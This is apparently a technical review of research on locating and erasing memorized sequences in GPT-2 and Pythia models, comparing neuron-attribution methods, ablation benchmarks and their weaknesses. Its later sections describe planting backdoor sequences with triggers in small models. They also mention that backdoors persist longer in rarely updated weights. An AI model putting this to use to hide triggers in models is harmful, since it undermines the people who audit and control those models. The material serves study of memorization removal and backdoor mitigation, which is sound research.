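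Activations is the weakest method in the GPT-2 models on the shorter lists, but it beats Integrated Gradients in both Pythia models when 0.1% of neurons are trained, and the gap widens on the longer lists. One possible reason is that Activations uses absolute values, so a trained neuron with a large contribution ranks high whether it raises or lowers the probability of the right token. Zero-Out and Integrated Gradients rank a neuron at the bottom if its own effect is negative, even if it belongs to a group that stores the sentence.

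Chang and colleagues conclude that all five methods show "promising localization ability". All five beat random selection in every test, but "promising" is a generous description of the Activations method in GPT2-XL, since it finds 2.1% of the trained neurons, compared with 1.0% expected by chance.

### One result in counts

An injection at 0.1% trains about 307 of the 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT2-XL. Hard Concrete's top 0.1% of neurons includes 47.5% of those 307, or about 146. A random list of the same length would include less than one on average.

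When the method selects the top 0.5% of neurons, recall rises to 68.0%, which means it finds about 209 trained neurons and misses the other 98. But the list now has 32 neurons in each layer, or 1,536 in total, so only about 14% of them are correct. Making the list five times longer added 63 trained neurons and almost 1,200 untrained ones.

Anyone editing this model would have to choose between a list that misses half the trained neurons and one in which six of every seven neurons are wrong. Recall alone doesn't show this tradeoff because adding wrong neurons never lowers it, so a method that selected every neuron in the model would score 100%.

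The scoring rule also limits the score a method can get with the shorter lists. The researchers draw the 307 neurons from the whole model, so some layers receive three and others ten, but each method names about six in every layer. Even a perfect method would therefore find only about 81% of them in GPT2-XL. In GPT-2, where the quota is three neurons per layer, the maximum is about 77%, and Slimming's 58.9% is about three quarters of that maximum. With the longer lists, a perfect method could find almost all the neurons, so the quota can't explain why Hard Concrete still misses 98 in GPT2-XL.

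Ranking all the model's neurons together removes the ceiling, and in GPT-2 this raised Slimming from 58.9% to 62.7% and Zero-Out from 54.1% to 57.4%. In other models it often made results worse because the methods favor the bottom layers. Integrated Gradients fell from 13.8% to 2.5% in GPT2-XL, and Hard Concrete fell from 46.4% to 28.7% in Pythia-6.9B.

### Other sentences, other neurons and chance

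Chang and colleagues tested whether the results depended on the particular sentences or on the random choice of neurons, using GPT-2 with 0.1% of neurons trained.

They first added definitions of entities from 2022 and 2023, bringing the total to 328 sentences, and kept the settings they had already chosen for each method. No average moved by more than 2 percentage points. For example, Hard Concrete's recall on the shorter list went from 56.4% to 58.3%, and Activations stayed at 11.1%. Some agreement was inevitable because the larger set includes the original 156 sentences, but the 172 new ones would have shifted the averages if their results had been very different.

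They then stored each of the 156 sentences again, in a different random set of neurons. The averages changed by at most 1.5 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Neither check included Zero-Out or the larger models, where the methods differ most.

Chang and colleagues used paired t-tests, which compare two methods sentence by sentence, to check whether the mask methods' lead over Integrated Gradients could be due to chance. They tested 24 settings (four models, two injection sizes and three list lengths), so they divided the usual 5% threshold by 24 to reduce the risk of a false positive. Slimming's lead was significant in all 24 settings and Hard Concrete's in 23. The exception was the shortest list for GPT-2 with 0.1% of neurons trained, where Hard Concrete scored 56.4% and Integrated Gradients 53.5% (p = 0.006, above the threshold of about 0.002).

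These significance tests don't assess Hard Concrete's lead over Zero-Out, which scores within 3 points of it in the same GPT-2 setting. A small p-value also can't show that the localization test itself is a good model of memorization.

### Trained neurons that store nothing

The benchmark counts every trained neuron as a correct answer, but some of them may contribute nothing to the recitation. The sum from the first section, o = Σ hᵢvᵢ, shows how this can happen. The gradient that training uses to adjust an output vector is

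∂ℓ/∂vᵢ = Σ hᵢ,ₜ · ∂ℓ/∂oₜ

where the sum runs over the tokens of the sentence. If the neuron's activation hᵢ,ₜ is close to zero on every token, the gradient is close to zero too, and ordinary gradient descent will hardly change the vector. Even a vector that does change has no effect while its activation is zero. The neuron is still in the answer key, though, and a method that correctly ignores it loses points.

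Training also doesn't need to use all the numbers it can adjust in order to store a single sentence. An output vector in GPT2-XL has 1,600 numbers, so an injection at 0.1% can adjust about 491,000, and one at 1% can adjust about 4.9 million.

Chang and colleagues reply that recall is higher when they train fewer neurons. With less spare capacity, each trained neuron is more likely to be needed, so the answer key should be more accurate. In the table, when the list is the same size as the injection, Hard Concrete's recall in GPT2-XL rises from 29.7% when 1% of neurons are trained to 47.5% when 0.1% are. Recall also rises in the other three models.

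This is reasonable evidence that the smaller injection is the better test, but it also suggests that the objection was right about the larger one. It doesn't show how many of the neurons trained at 0.1% still play no part in storing the sentence. If only 200 of the 307 trained neurons in GPT2-XL contributed, a method that found exactly those 200 would score 65%. A more direct check would be to restore each trained vector to its original value and measure whether the model recites the sentence less accurately.

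Until someone does this, the scores are more useful for comparing methods than as absolute measurements. Recall of 47.5% doesn't mean that a method has found 47.5% of what the model stored. All the methods are scored against the same set of neurons, so idle neurons in that set lower every method's score, though not necessarily by the same amount.

### Storage by injection and by ordinary training

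Boglioni and colleagues criticize the injection for training the chosen weights on the new sentence alone, without any general text. In ordinary training, if a change helped with one sentence but spoiled many others, training on the other texts would soon counteract it. The injection has no such check. If a definition begins with "The", the model has to learn to continue that single word with the rest of the definition, although many other sentences begin the same way. The change needed to do this may be larger than the traces that ordinary memorization leaves, and easier to find.

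Training could also leave marks that have little to do with the sentence's content. For example, if it made the chosen vectors longer, Activations would score them higher because its formula includes vector length. Boglioni and colleagues checked for such marks in their own benchmark, which stores personal details in chosen weights during continued pretraining on mixed text. They trained a classifier to recognize the chosen weights from the model's own components. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing, so little distinguished the chosen weights from the others. This is reassuring about their models, but the injection by Chang and colleagues is much more concentrated training and would need its own check.

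The location is artificial too. Chang and colleagues spread the sentence evenly over all the feed-forward layers and put none of it in attention weights. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied where ordinary training makes the changes that help a model memorize. They took saved copies of Pythia models from different stages of training, simulated one more training step on a batch that included a given sequence, and calculated how much each part of the network contributed to predicting that sequence better.

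In Pythia-1B, the contributions came from across the model but peaked in the lower layers. Feed-forward weights contributed most, which supports the decision to look there. But attention weights contributed much more for memorized sequences than for comparable text the model hadn't memorized. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, Eichin and colleagues could stop the recitations by intervening on a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. This shows that the head is necessary for recitation, but the text may be stored elsewhere. Their simulated steps are also approximate, because the Pythia releases lack some information used in the original training.

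The methods tend to select neurons in the bottom layers, which lowers their recall when the researchers spread a sentence evenly across the layers. If memorized text sits mostly in the lower layers, this tendency might be partly correct for naturally memorized text. It might also be a quirk of the scoring formulas, and the injection benchmark can't show which explanation is right.

Another difference is that an injected sentence never competes with updates from other text, because training stops as soon as the model can recite it. Eichin and colleagues found that when a memorized sequence occurs more than five times in the training data, updates from other text constantly weaken what the lower layers have learned, and repetition restores it. This happens much less with memorized sequences that occur five times or fewer.

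Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, planted sequences more realistically. They continued pretraining Pythia models on the usual data, inserting new sequences at regular intervals and updating all the weights. They also trained a control model in the same way without the new sequences. After one exposure to a sequence in a batch of 128, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce only about 12 tokens of it at best.

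Huang and colleagues compared a 160-million-parameter model trained on many repetitions of a sequence with a control model that had never seen it. The control model correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens that the first model had apparently memorized. For the remaining tokens, they copied internal signals from the first model into the control model. In most layers, when copying a component's output made the control model produce the next memorized token, copying only the component's input also worked more than half the time, with the control model's own weights computing the output. Recitation thus relies heavily on weights that contain no information specific to that text.

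The same is presumably true after an injection. Chang and colleagues describe the trained weights as the only ones responsible for memorizing the sentence. That is right if "responsible" means storing it, since the other weights were frozen. But the frozen neurons still supply the grammar and common phrases, and the model may fail to recite the sentence without them. If a method selects one of these neurons, the benchmark counts it as an error, even though the recitation may depend on it. Some of the 1,327 errors on Hard Concrete's longer list for GPT2-XL could be neurons of this kind.

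A high score is good evidence that a method can find a sentence stored in a few hundred scattered feed-forward neurons. The task is demanding, with 307 targets among 307,200 neurons, and a method that does no better than chance would be hard to trust on natural text. But a high score can't show that ordinary training stores sentences in such small sets, because the researchers imposed that arrangement.

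### No other sentence to tell apart

The injection benchmark has no negative sequences, which are other memorized texts that should be unaffected when the located neurons are ablated. Each altered model contains one injected sentence, and the score depends only on how many of the neurons trained to store it a method finds. Suppose two methods each name 1,536 neurons in GPT2-XL, including 209 of the trained ones. The other neurons on the first list hardly affect anything, while those on the second are essential for reciting the MIT license, the Bible and most other text the model has memorized. Both methods score 68.0%, but ablating the second list would do far more damage.

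A stricter version of the test would store two sentences in separate sets of neurons in the same model and check whether a method can find one set without the other. A method that just picked out recently trained neurons would fail this test, although it could do very well when only one sentence is stored.

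## Does removing the located neurons erase a sequence and spare the rest?

In their deletion benchmark (DEL), Chang and colleagues ablate the neurons that a method locates for one naturally memorized sequence, the target. They measure how much the model loses of the target and of other memorized sequences, and whether it becomes worse at predicting ordinary text. If the method were perfect, ablating the neurons it locates would erase the target and change nothing else.

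### Collecting the sequences

The research group EleutherAI published the batches of text it used to train the Pythia models. Chang and colleagues drew 102,400 sequences at random from these batches and kept those that met the first section's criteria for memorization, with a 32-token prefix and a 48-token suffix. Between 500 and 1,000 sequences remained for each of the two larger Pythia models. The researchers used 505 per model, including five for choosing settings. Many are boilerplate, such as a description of computer hardware, a publisher's contact details and an invitation to join a Pokémon forum.

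Chang and colleagues also had to remove near-duplicates, which were common even though EleutherAI had already deduplicated the training data. If two sequences differ by only a few words, a method that erases one should erase the other, and the benchmark would wrongly count that as damage. They compared sequences by their shared runs of five tokens and kept only the best-memorized sequence from each group of near-duplicates.

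This approach failed for GPT2-XL, whose training data they didn't have. Searches of several public text collections found fewer than ten memorized sequences, so they looked for candidates by hand, including famous poems, speeches and ordered lists. They collected 105, of which 31 came from an earlier study, and set the prefix and suffix of each by trial and error. The GPT2-XL and Pythia results therefore differ in the kind of text as well as the model, so a gap between them may have little to do with model size.

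### Ablating neurons and measuring the loss

For each target, Chang and colleagues ablate the top 0.1% or 0.5% of neurons in every layer except the bottom one. In Pythia-6.9B, that is about 500 or 2,500 neurons. In a separate experiment, ablating neurons in the bottom layer of GPT2-XL made the model lose much of its other memorized text along with the target. This suggests that the bottom layer does general processing needed for any text.

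The loss on the target is the drop in token accuracy, in percentage points. Before ablation, average accuracy is 99.3% in GPT2-XL, 98.8% in Pythia-2.8B and 99.7% in Pythia-6.9B. With a 48-token suffix, a loss of 10 points means about five more wrong tokens. Another reported measure is the rise in Levenshtein distance.

The negative sequences are all the other memorized sequences in the same model's collection, about 500 for each Pythia model and 100 for GPT2-XL. Chang and colleagues measure the damage to these sequences as the average drop in token accuracy. They measure general damage by perplexity on 2,048 random passages of 128 tokens each. Before any neurons are removed, perplexity is 10.18 in GPT2-XL, 5.58 in Pythia-2.8B and 5.24 in Pythia-6.9B.

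Each cell in the table gives the result of ablating 0.1% of neurons, followed by the result for 0.5%. Zero-Out again has no results for Pythia-6.9B.

| Model | Method | Target accuracy lost (points) | Negative accuracy lost (points) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Hard Concrete | 34.6 / 57.1 | 2.4 / 4.8 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| | Slimming | 30.5 / 57.8 | 3.5 / 6.4 | 0.02 / 0.17 |
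| | Zero-Out | 29.8 / 46.1 | 3.1 / 4.8 | 0.03 / 0.09 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 25.8 / 40.8 | 2.2 / 3.4 | 0.01 / 0.05 |
| | Activations | 14.8 / 29.5 | 3.0 / 4.7 | 0.11 / 0.16 |
| | Random | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.00 / 0.03 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Hard Concrete | 29.0 / 53.2 | 3.7 / 10.5 | 0.23 / 0.56 |
| | Slimming | 17.4 / 45.1 | 3.3 / 7.0 | 0.26 / 0.49 |
| | Zero-Out | 14.8 / 25.9 | 1.1 / 2.5 | 0.21 / 0.35 |
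| | Integrated Gradients | 16.7 / 30.3 | 0.9 / 2.1 | 0.09 / 0.18 |
| | Activations | 13.0 / 25.5 | 3.1 / 6.1 | 0.11 / 0.20 |
| | Random | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.00 / 0.02 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Hard Concrete | 29.2 / 57.7 | 3.8 / 14.7 | 0.16 / 0.52 |
| | Slimming | 24.1 / 48.7 | 4.2 / 11.3 | 0.23 / 0.58 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 16.9 / 32.3 | 2.3 / 4.9 | 0.27 / 0.37 |
| | Activations | 11.5 / 26.8 | 2.5 / 8.1 | 0.12 / 0.45 |
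| | Random | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.00 / 0.02 |

Ablating random neurons has almost no effect, while every localization method finds neurons that matter much more to the target than to the negatives. Hard Concrete has the largest effect on the target in the Pythia models. Ablating 0.5% of neurons in Pythia-6.9B with this method lowers accuracy on the target by 57.7 points, or about 28 of 48 tokens, and moves the suffix 110 characters further from the original, which averages 167 characters. Integrated Gradients lowers accuracy by 32.3 points. Hard Concrete's advantage over Integrated Gradients on the target is statistically significant in all six comparisons. Slimming's advantage over Integrated Gradients is significant in five, all except Pythia-2.8B at 0.1%.

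After the neurons located by Hard Concrete are ablated, Pythia-6.9B still predicts about 42% of the target's tokens. That might be close to complete erasure, because a model can guess many tokens in text it hasn't memorized. Eichin and colleagues found that Pythia-1B, early in training, predicted a little over 40% of the tokens in comparison texts it never learned to recite. The models and texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that complete forgetting wouldn't reduce accuracy to zero.

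Each negative loses fewer tokens than the target, but there are about 500 negatives, so their combined loss is much larger. At 0.5% in Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete removes 28 tokens from the target and about 7 from each negative, or some 3,500 across all the negatives. Integrated Gradients removes about 16 from the target and about 1,200 from the negatives in total. The damage is uneven, and some of it falls on related passages, such as other mailing addresses when the target is an address.

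Zero-Out erases less than both mask methods in every test, even though its scores come from almost the same operation the benchmark performs. Chang and colleagues conclude that the effects of ablating neurons one at a time don't reliably predict the effect of ablating them together. In Pythia-2.8B, Integrated Gradients erases more than Zero-Out and does less damage, although it only estimates each neuron's effect.

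The negatives also provide a stricter control than random neurons. Each sequence serves as the target in turn, so the average loss on negatives equals the average loss on a sequence from ablating the neurons located for another sequence. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies the same check to tasks such as addition and multiple-choice questions. The specificity gap is the loss from ablating a task's own components minus the average loss from ablating those located for other tasks. With one attribution method, the gap was 29.4 points for individual neurons but 0.7 for whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. For most tasks, the larger components located for the task were necessary for it, but about equally necessary for other tasks.

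By the same calculation, the gap in Pythia-6.9B at 0.5% is 43.0 points for Hard Concrete and 27.4 for Integrated Gradients. Boglioni and colleagues read Chang and colleagues' work as showing that memorized sequences largely share the located neurons. "Largely" is a strong word for these averages, since a negative loses about a quarter as much as the target under Hard Concrete and less than a sixth as much under Integrated Gradients.

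### Comparing methods at similar erasure

At 0.5% in Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete does three times as much damage to the negatives as Integrated Gradients, but it also erases far more of the target. The methods' selectivity is easier to compare at settings that erase about the same amount of the target. Hard Concrete at 0.1% lowers the target's score by 29.2 points and the negatives' by 3.8, while Integrated Gradients at 0.5% lowers them by 32.3 and 4.9. At this level of erasure the two methods are about equally selective, and Hard Concrete removes only a fifth as many neurons.

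In Pythia-2.8B, Integrated Gradients does better than Hard Concrete on the same comparison. Removing the neurons it locates lowers the target's score by 30.3 points and the negatives' by 2.1, compared with 29.0 and 3.7 for Hard Concrete. It also raises perplexity slightly less.

Drawing a straight line between each method's two settings gives a rough estimate of the damage each would do if all the methods erased equally. The last three columns show the points lost on negatives.

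| Model | Target accuracy lost | Hard Concrete | Integrated Gradients | Slimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 35 points | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 30 points | 4.0 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30 points | 4.1 | 4.5 | 5.9 |

On this measure, Slimming is the least selective of the three methods in every model, although it always erases more than Integrated Gradients when both ablate the same number of neurons. Neither Hard Concrete nor Integrated Gradients is consistently more selective than the other. The estimates use only two points per method, and the true curves may bend between them. Chang and colleagues also tested only the losses on the target for statistical significance, so a difference as small as the one between 4.1 and 4.5 could be due to chance.

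Activations never reaches 30 points of erasure, but it performs poorly at the levels it does reach. Removing the 0.5% of neurons it selects in Pythia-2.8B lowers the target by 25.5 points and the negatives by 6.1, whereas Zero-Out lowers the target by 25.9 and the negatives by only 2.5.

Comparing methods at a fixed number of ablated neurons can mislead because some methods pick more influential neurons than others. Ablating the top 0.5% picked by Hard Concrete erases more of the target than Integrated Gradients does at any level in these tests. When the share of ablated neurons in Pythia-6.9B rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, Hard Concrete's effect on the target doubles, but its effect on the negatives almost quadruples. Integrated Gradients might do just as much damage if we ablated enough of the neurons it picks to remove 57.7 points of the target, but Chang and colleagues stopped at 0.5%.

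Someone who wants to remove a passage has little reason to care whether it takes 500 neurons or 2,500, as long as the rest of the model still works. The number matters more to a researcher who wants to know how few neurons the model depends on to recite the passage, and Hard Concrete's results are the most informative for that question.

### One layer or 47

If a model stored a memorized passage in a single layer, ablating neurons in that layer should work better than ablating the same number across the whole model. Chang and colleagues tested this in GPT2-XL, using Integrated Gradients to score the neurons. They ablated the top 4.7% of neurons in one layer, about 300 neurons, and repeated this for every layer. Their usual test spread the same number of ablated neurons over 47 layers.

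Spreading the neurons over 47 layers erased more of the target than concentrating them in any single layer except the bottom one. Ablating 300 neurons in the bottom layer also erased a large part of the negatives. The researchers repeated the experiment with Zero-Out and Activations, and also tried ablating 1,500 neurons in one layer. Even that erased less than ablating 300 spread over 47 layers, except in the bottom layers. They couldn't run the same comparison for the mask methods without training new masks for each layer.

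Chang and colleagues conclude that memorized information is spread over many layers, with only a few weights in each mainly responsible. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) had reported a similar pattern for individual training examples, whose memorization depended on a few neurons spread over many layers.

The experiment is good evidence that no single layer produces the memorized passage alone, but it is weaker evidence about where the passage is stored. When an experimenter ablates neurons in one layer, the other 47 are intact and may compensate. Ablating a few neurons in every layer also damages the layers that might have compensated, and it changes the input to each later layer. The spread-out ablation could therefore erase the passage more effectively even if some layers only help to process it and store little that is specific to it.

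### Why ablate instead of edit?

Chang and colleagues prefer ablation to editing because it leaves the experimenter less freedom. Ablating a given set of neurons has only one possible result. Editing the output vectors of 300 neurons in GPT2-XL involves about 480,000 numbers, which an optimizer could adjust to suppress a passage stored elsewhere.

This is a fair argument, and it also applies to the mask methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, even though they use an optimizer to choose their neurons. Their training doesn't reward choosing neurons whose removal would disrupt the model's recitation of the sequence, so the deletion benchmark tests them on something they weren't optimized for.

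### Stopping a recitation without removing the text

A successful ablation shows that the model needs those neurons to recite the target, at least under the conditions of the test, but not that the neurons store the text. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) give an example with the same three models. They trained an on/off switch for each attention head, turning off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia articles. They used no memorized sequences to choose the heads.

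In GPT2-XL, this procedure turned off 729 of 1,200 heads. The number of sequences the model reproduced exactly from a 32-token prompt fell from 5,540 to 473, while perplexity on other Wikipedia articles improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Turning off 729 random heads reduced the count further, to 330, but raised perplexity to 147. In Pythia-6.9B, turning off 374 chosen heads reduced the count from 20,000 to 3,500, and perplexity again improved slightly.

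A perplexity check detects the damage from removing random heads, but removing the chosen heads passes the check. Removing the chosen heads stops the model from reciting most memorized sequences, but it doesn't locate any particular one, because the same heads are removed whichever sequence is the target. The negatives, which are the memorized sequences that should survive the deletion, would show this, so they are the most informative part of the deletion benchmark.

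Some evidence also suggests that the pruned models retain some of the text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured the gap between the scores of the model's two most probable tokens, which shows how strongly it favors one continuation. In GPT2-XL, pruning reduced the gap on memorized sequences from 7.68 to 3.86, still more than twice the 1.76 on other text. The remaining difference may only mean that memorized passages are more predictable, but the researchers warn that longer prompts or random sampling might still recover training data.

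The single attention head that Eichin and colleagues identified is an even smaller bottleneck. Zeroing this head, in the bottom layer of one of the smaller Pythia models, left only 6 of 64 memorized sequences extractable. It also raised the loss on comparison texts by about 0.25, a 28% increase in perplexity. A single head that nearly all the sequences depend on is much more likely to be part of a shared mechanism than to store each of them. The same search found no such head in the models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

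Negatives can't rule out a trigger, of the kind discussed in the first section, that serves only one sequence. Ablating it would leave everything else intact, so the method that found it would get an excellent score even though the text would still be in the weights.

The size of the losses is some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Under teacher forcing, a model that had lost only the start of a passage should soon predict the rest correctly. Hard Concrete removes more than half of the suffix tokens, which is too many for a trigger that matters only at the start. But a mechanism that keeps a recitation going could still explain the losses. Lasy and colleagues found that the connections that start a recitation in GPT-Neo-125m can also control whether it continues.

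Damage to other text doesn't prove that a method found the wrong neurons. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a model whose training allowed repeated text to change only certain feed-forward neurons, so the researchers knew where that text was stored. Removing those neurons still made the model worse at other text.

### What zeroing does to the rest of the network

Part of the loss after an ablation may come from the unusual state that zeroing creates. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that an unusual zero can act as a strong signal to later components, even though the experimenter meant to remove a signal. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that the researchers had to keep more of the model to preserve its performance with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

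*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation removes information that varies across the texts used for the average and keeps information that is constant. If a neuron's activation is about 3 on nearly all text and 3.2 on the target, zeroing it removes the full 3.2, but mean ablation changes it by only about 0.2. If the activation is close to 0 on most text and 3 on the target, both kinds of ablation remove almost all of the neuron's contribution. Mean ablation would thus tend to spare neurons whose activations are similar on every text, which should reduce the damage to negatives.

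The results in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* fit this expectation. Switching from zero to mean ablation for individual neurons increased the average specificity gap from 29.4 to 36.1 points with one attribution method and from 26.8 to 30.7 with another. The accuracy losses under the two kinds of ablation were strongly correlated (0.86 and 0.80), so the broad pattern was similar. The paper tested short tasks in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and memorized passages might behave differently.

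Resample ablation replaces an activation with the one from another, randomly chosen text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses a constant chosen to keep the model's loss as low as possible, so any remaining loss is less likely to come from a badly chosen value. Path patching replaces only the signals on particular connections between components, using signals from a different input.

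Patching requires a contrasting text, and it isn't obvious what would suit a memorized poem or software license. Lasy and colleagues had to build special pairs of prompts, and their results depended heavily on those pairs. In one experiment, the model normally chose the memorized token 97% of the time. The rate fell to 13% when every connection carried signals from a prompt that led away from the passage, and to 11% when only 14 connections were patched. Zeroing those 14 reduced it to 0%, and mean ablation reduced it to 0.05%.

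A rate of 0% is lower than the rate when no signal from the memorized passage gets through, so it does not show perfect erasure. Lasy and colleagues suspect that replacing activations in this way pushes the model too far from its normal state. In this case, mean ablation was hardly any better than zeroing.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only zero ablation. The unusual state it puts the model in isn't a serious objection for someone who wants to delete a passage, because they can judge the modified model by what it recites and how well it predicts other text. It matters more for the claim that the ablated neurons were responsible for the passage. Repeating the benchmark with mean ablation would show how much of the damage to negatives comes from setting the neurons to zero rather than to their mean activation.

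### The effect of teacher forcing

The loss figures don't show whether a model can still recite a passage on its own. Chang and colleagues used free generation to select the sequences, but they calculated the post-ablation losses from teacher-forced predictions. Teacher forcing makes both the erasure and the damage look smaller than they would in normal use.

The difference matters most for the negatives. Ablating the 0.1% of neurons that Hard Concrete locates in Pythia-6.9B leaves average accuracy on the negatives at about 96%. If errors were spread evenly and independently, only about 13% of the 48-token suffixes would be fully correct. At 0.5%, accuracy is about 85%, and under the same assumption fewer than one suffix in a thousand would be fully correct. Real errors cluster in certain sequences, so many more suffixes probably remain correct, but a loss of a few points could still mean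 the model no longer recites a substantial share of the negatives exactly.

Exact generation is an imperfect measure too, because it can change for reasons unrelated to memory. Eichin and colleagues couldn't reproduce 10% to 20% of the sequences they sampled from a published list of text memorized by the Pythia models, probably because of tiny numerical differences in hardware and software. Only a small share of the tokens differed, so token accuracy barely changed. They measured both token accuracy and exact generation after their ablations. Doing the same in the deletion benchmark would show how many negatives the model can still generate in full.

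## Does it help to search for individual weights instead of neurons?

Ablating a neuron can remove more than the experimenter wants. In GPT2-XL, it cancels an output vector of 1,600 numbers, some of which may matter for the target sequence and others for different text. Setting single weights to zero would be more precise. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and the output vector (1, 3), so it adds (2, 6) to its layer's output. Ablating the neuron removes both numbers, while setting only the second weight to zero removes the 6 and keeps the 2, which may matter for other text.

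*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compares eleven methods that locate part of a model and remove it. Five are the neuron methods that Chang and colleagues tested, and the other six select individual weights. The researchers also tried regularization during training, which didn't reliably prevent memorization, and fine-tuning afterwards, which removed memorization but was slow whenever it preserved the model's performance.

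### Planting sequences in small models

Trying many methods and settings on a large model takes a lot of compute, so Sakarvadia and colleagues built TinyMem, a collection of GPT-2-style models with between 418,000 and 9.6 million parameters. They trained some models on Wikipedia articles and others on number sequences. In one number task, each term is the previous term plus a fixed number. In another, each term is the previous term multiplied by a fixed number, modulo 20,134.

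The researchers planted two kinds of altered sequence in the training data. One kind, the noise sequence, has some of its terms moved up or down by 1. For example, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 might become 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11, 14. The model can't work out the 11 from the rule, so if it produces it, it has probably memorized the sequence. The researchers prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of the clean version and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50 tokens of the noisy version. For the Wikipedia models, they altered 1,000 passages and included 250 of them once, 250 ten times, 250 a hundred times and 250 a thousand times.

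A backdoor sequence contains a trigger, and every token after the trigger is the same. If the trigger is 10 and the repeated token is 2, then 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 becomes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 2, 2. Both the number models and the Wikipedia models learned all their backdoors within five passes through the training data but memorized noise gradually.

A backdoor is closer to a rule than to a memorized passage, since the model only has to learn to repeat one token whenever the trigger appears. For the number models, the researchers tested the backdoor on sequences held out of training, so the model couldn't have memorized them. Removing a backdoor therefore suppresses a general response, which is different from erasing one text.

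The researchers know which sequences they planted, but not which weights store them, because training adjusted all the weights on all the data. TinyMem therefore can't test whether a method finds the right weights, which the injection benchmark can. It instead measures how much memorization the method removes and how much the method damages the model, as the deletion benchmark does.

### Six ways to choose weights

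Greedy is the only one of the six that already existed. It comes from *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, which reports that removing an average of 5.1 units changed an image classifier's prediction for a mislabeled training image, compared with 15.7 units for a correctly labeled one. A unit in that work was a single weight in some layers and a whole channel in others.

In the language models, Greedy calculates a loss that counts other text positively and memorized sequences negatively. It sets the weight with the largest absolute gradient to zero, then repeats the process. It is slow because it removes weights one at a time.

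Durable adds up each weight's gradients over all the memorized sequences, then removes the weights with the largest totals in each layer in a single step. The idea comes from research on backdoors, which last longer if an attacker stores them in weights that ordinary training rarely changes. Sakarvadia and colleagues speculate that memorized sequences also end up in such weights. Durable-agg uses the same totals but ranks the weights of the whole model together.

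Greedy and both versions of Durable can choose the wrong weights because they rely on gradients. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, but setting a weight to zero changes it by its full value. Suppose one weight is 0.001 with a gradient of 10, and another is 0.5 with a gradient of 1. Setting the first to zero would change the loss by roughly 0.01, and setting the second to zero would change it by roughly 0.5, yet these methods would choose the first.

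Second Order Unlearning, or SOU, takes the size of the weight into account. Its score is

s = w² / (2c)

where w is the weight's value and c is its diagonal entry in an approximate inverse of the Hessian. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves as the weights change. The score estimates how much the loss on memorized sequences would rise without the weight, assuming that the loss is already close to a minimum. That is a fair assumption for text the model has memorized. Older pruning methods use such scores to find weights that they can safely remove, whereas SOU removes the weights with the highest scores. Its memory use grows with the square of the number of weights, so the researchers couldn't run it on models with billions of parameters.

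Subnet trains a mask over the model's weights while keeping the weights themselves frozen. It gives every weight a random starting score, then repeatedly sets the weights with the largest absolute scores in each layer to zero, measures the model's loss on the memorized sequences, and adjusts the scores to increase that loss. The experimenter fixes the number of removed weights in advance. Picking the largest scores is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful gradient, so Subnet uses a straight-through estimator, which ignores that choice when calculating the gradient and passes the result directly to the scores.

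Slimming and Hard Concrete also train masks, but they search for neurons that are sufficient for reciting a sequence. Subnet searches for weights whose removal stops the model from reciting it, which is what the test measures.

BalancedSubnet works like Subnet but adds a term that protects other text. It looks for the mask that minimizes

J = γ Σ L(other text) − (1 − γ) Σ L(memorized sequences)

where L is the model's loss on a sequence with the mask in place. The minus sign means that a higher loss on memorized sequences improves the result, while a higher loss on other text makes it worse. The constant γ sets the balance, and the researchers tried 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

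Suppose mask A raises the loss by 5 on a memorized sequence and by 0.1 on an ordinary one, while mask B raises them by 8 and 1. Subnet would select B because its objective includes only the loss on the memorized sequence. With γ = 0.9, A changes J by 0.09 − 0.5 = −0.41 and B changes it by 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1, so BalancedSubnet would select A, which gives the lower J. With γ = 0.5, BalancedSubnet would select B too.

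This objective protects a random sample of ordinary text but not other memorized sequences, so it doesn't penalize BalancedSubnet for removing weights that many memorized sequences share. Sakarvadia and colleagues also have each method remove all the memorized sequences together. Their comparison therefore has no negative sequences, and it can't show whether any method could erase one memorized sequence while keeping another.

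### Removal and damage in the small models

The table shows results for four-layer models, averaged over three runs. The first number in each cell is the percentage of planted sequences that the model still produces. The number after the slash is accuracy on clean sequences for the number models (higher is better) and perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text for the language models (lower is better). The number models in this table learned the multiplication task.

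| Method | Numbers, noise | Numbers, backdoor | Language, noise | Language, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 34.73 / 96.98 | 99.50 / 96.97 | 13.06 / 56.87 | 100.00 / 63.15 |
| *Neurons* | | | | |
| Hard Concrete | 9.11 / 94.66 | 0.16 / 96.94 | 0.00 / 69.94 | 100.00 / 62.99 |
| Slimming | 2.98 / 90.32 | 25.25 / 95.98 | 0.00 / 62.07 | 100.00 / 63.03 |
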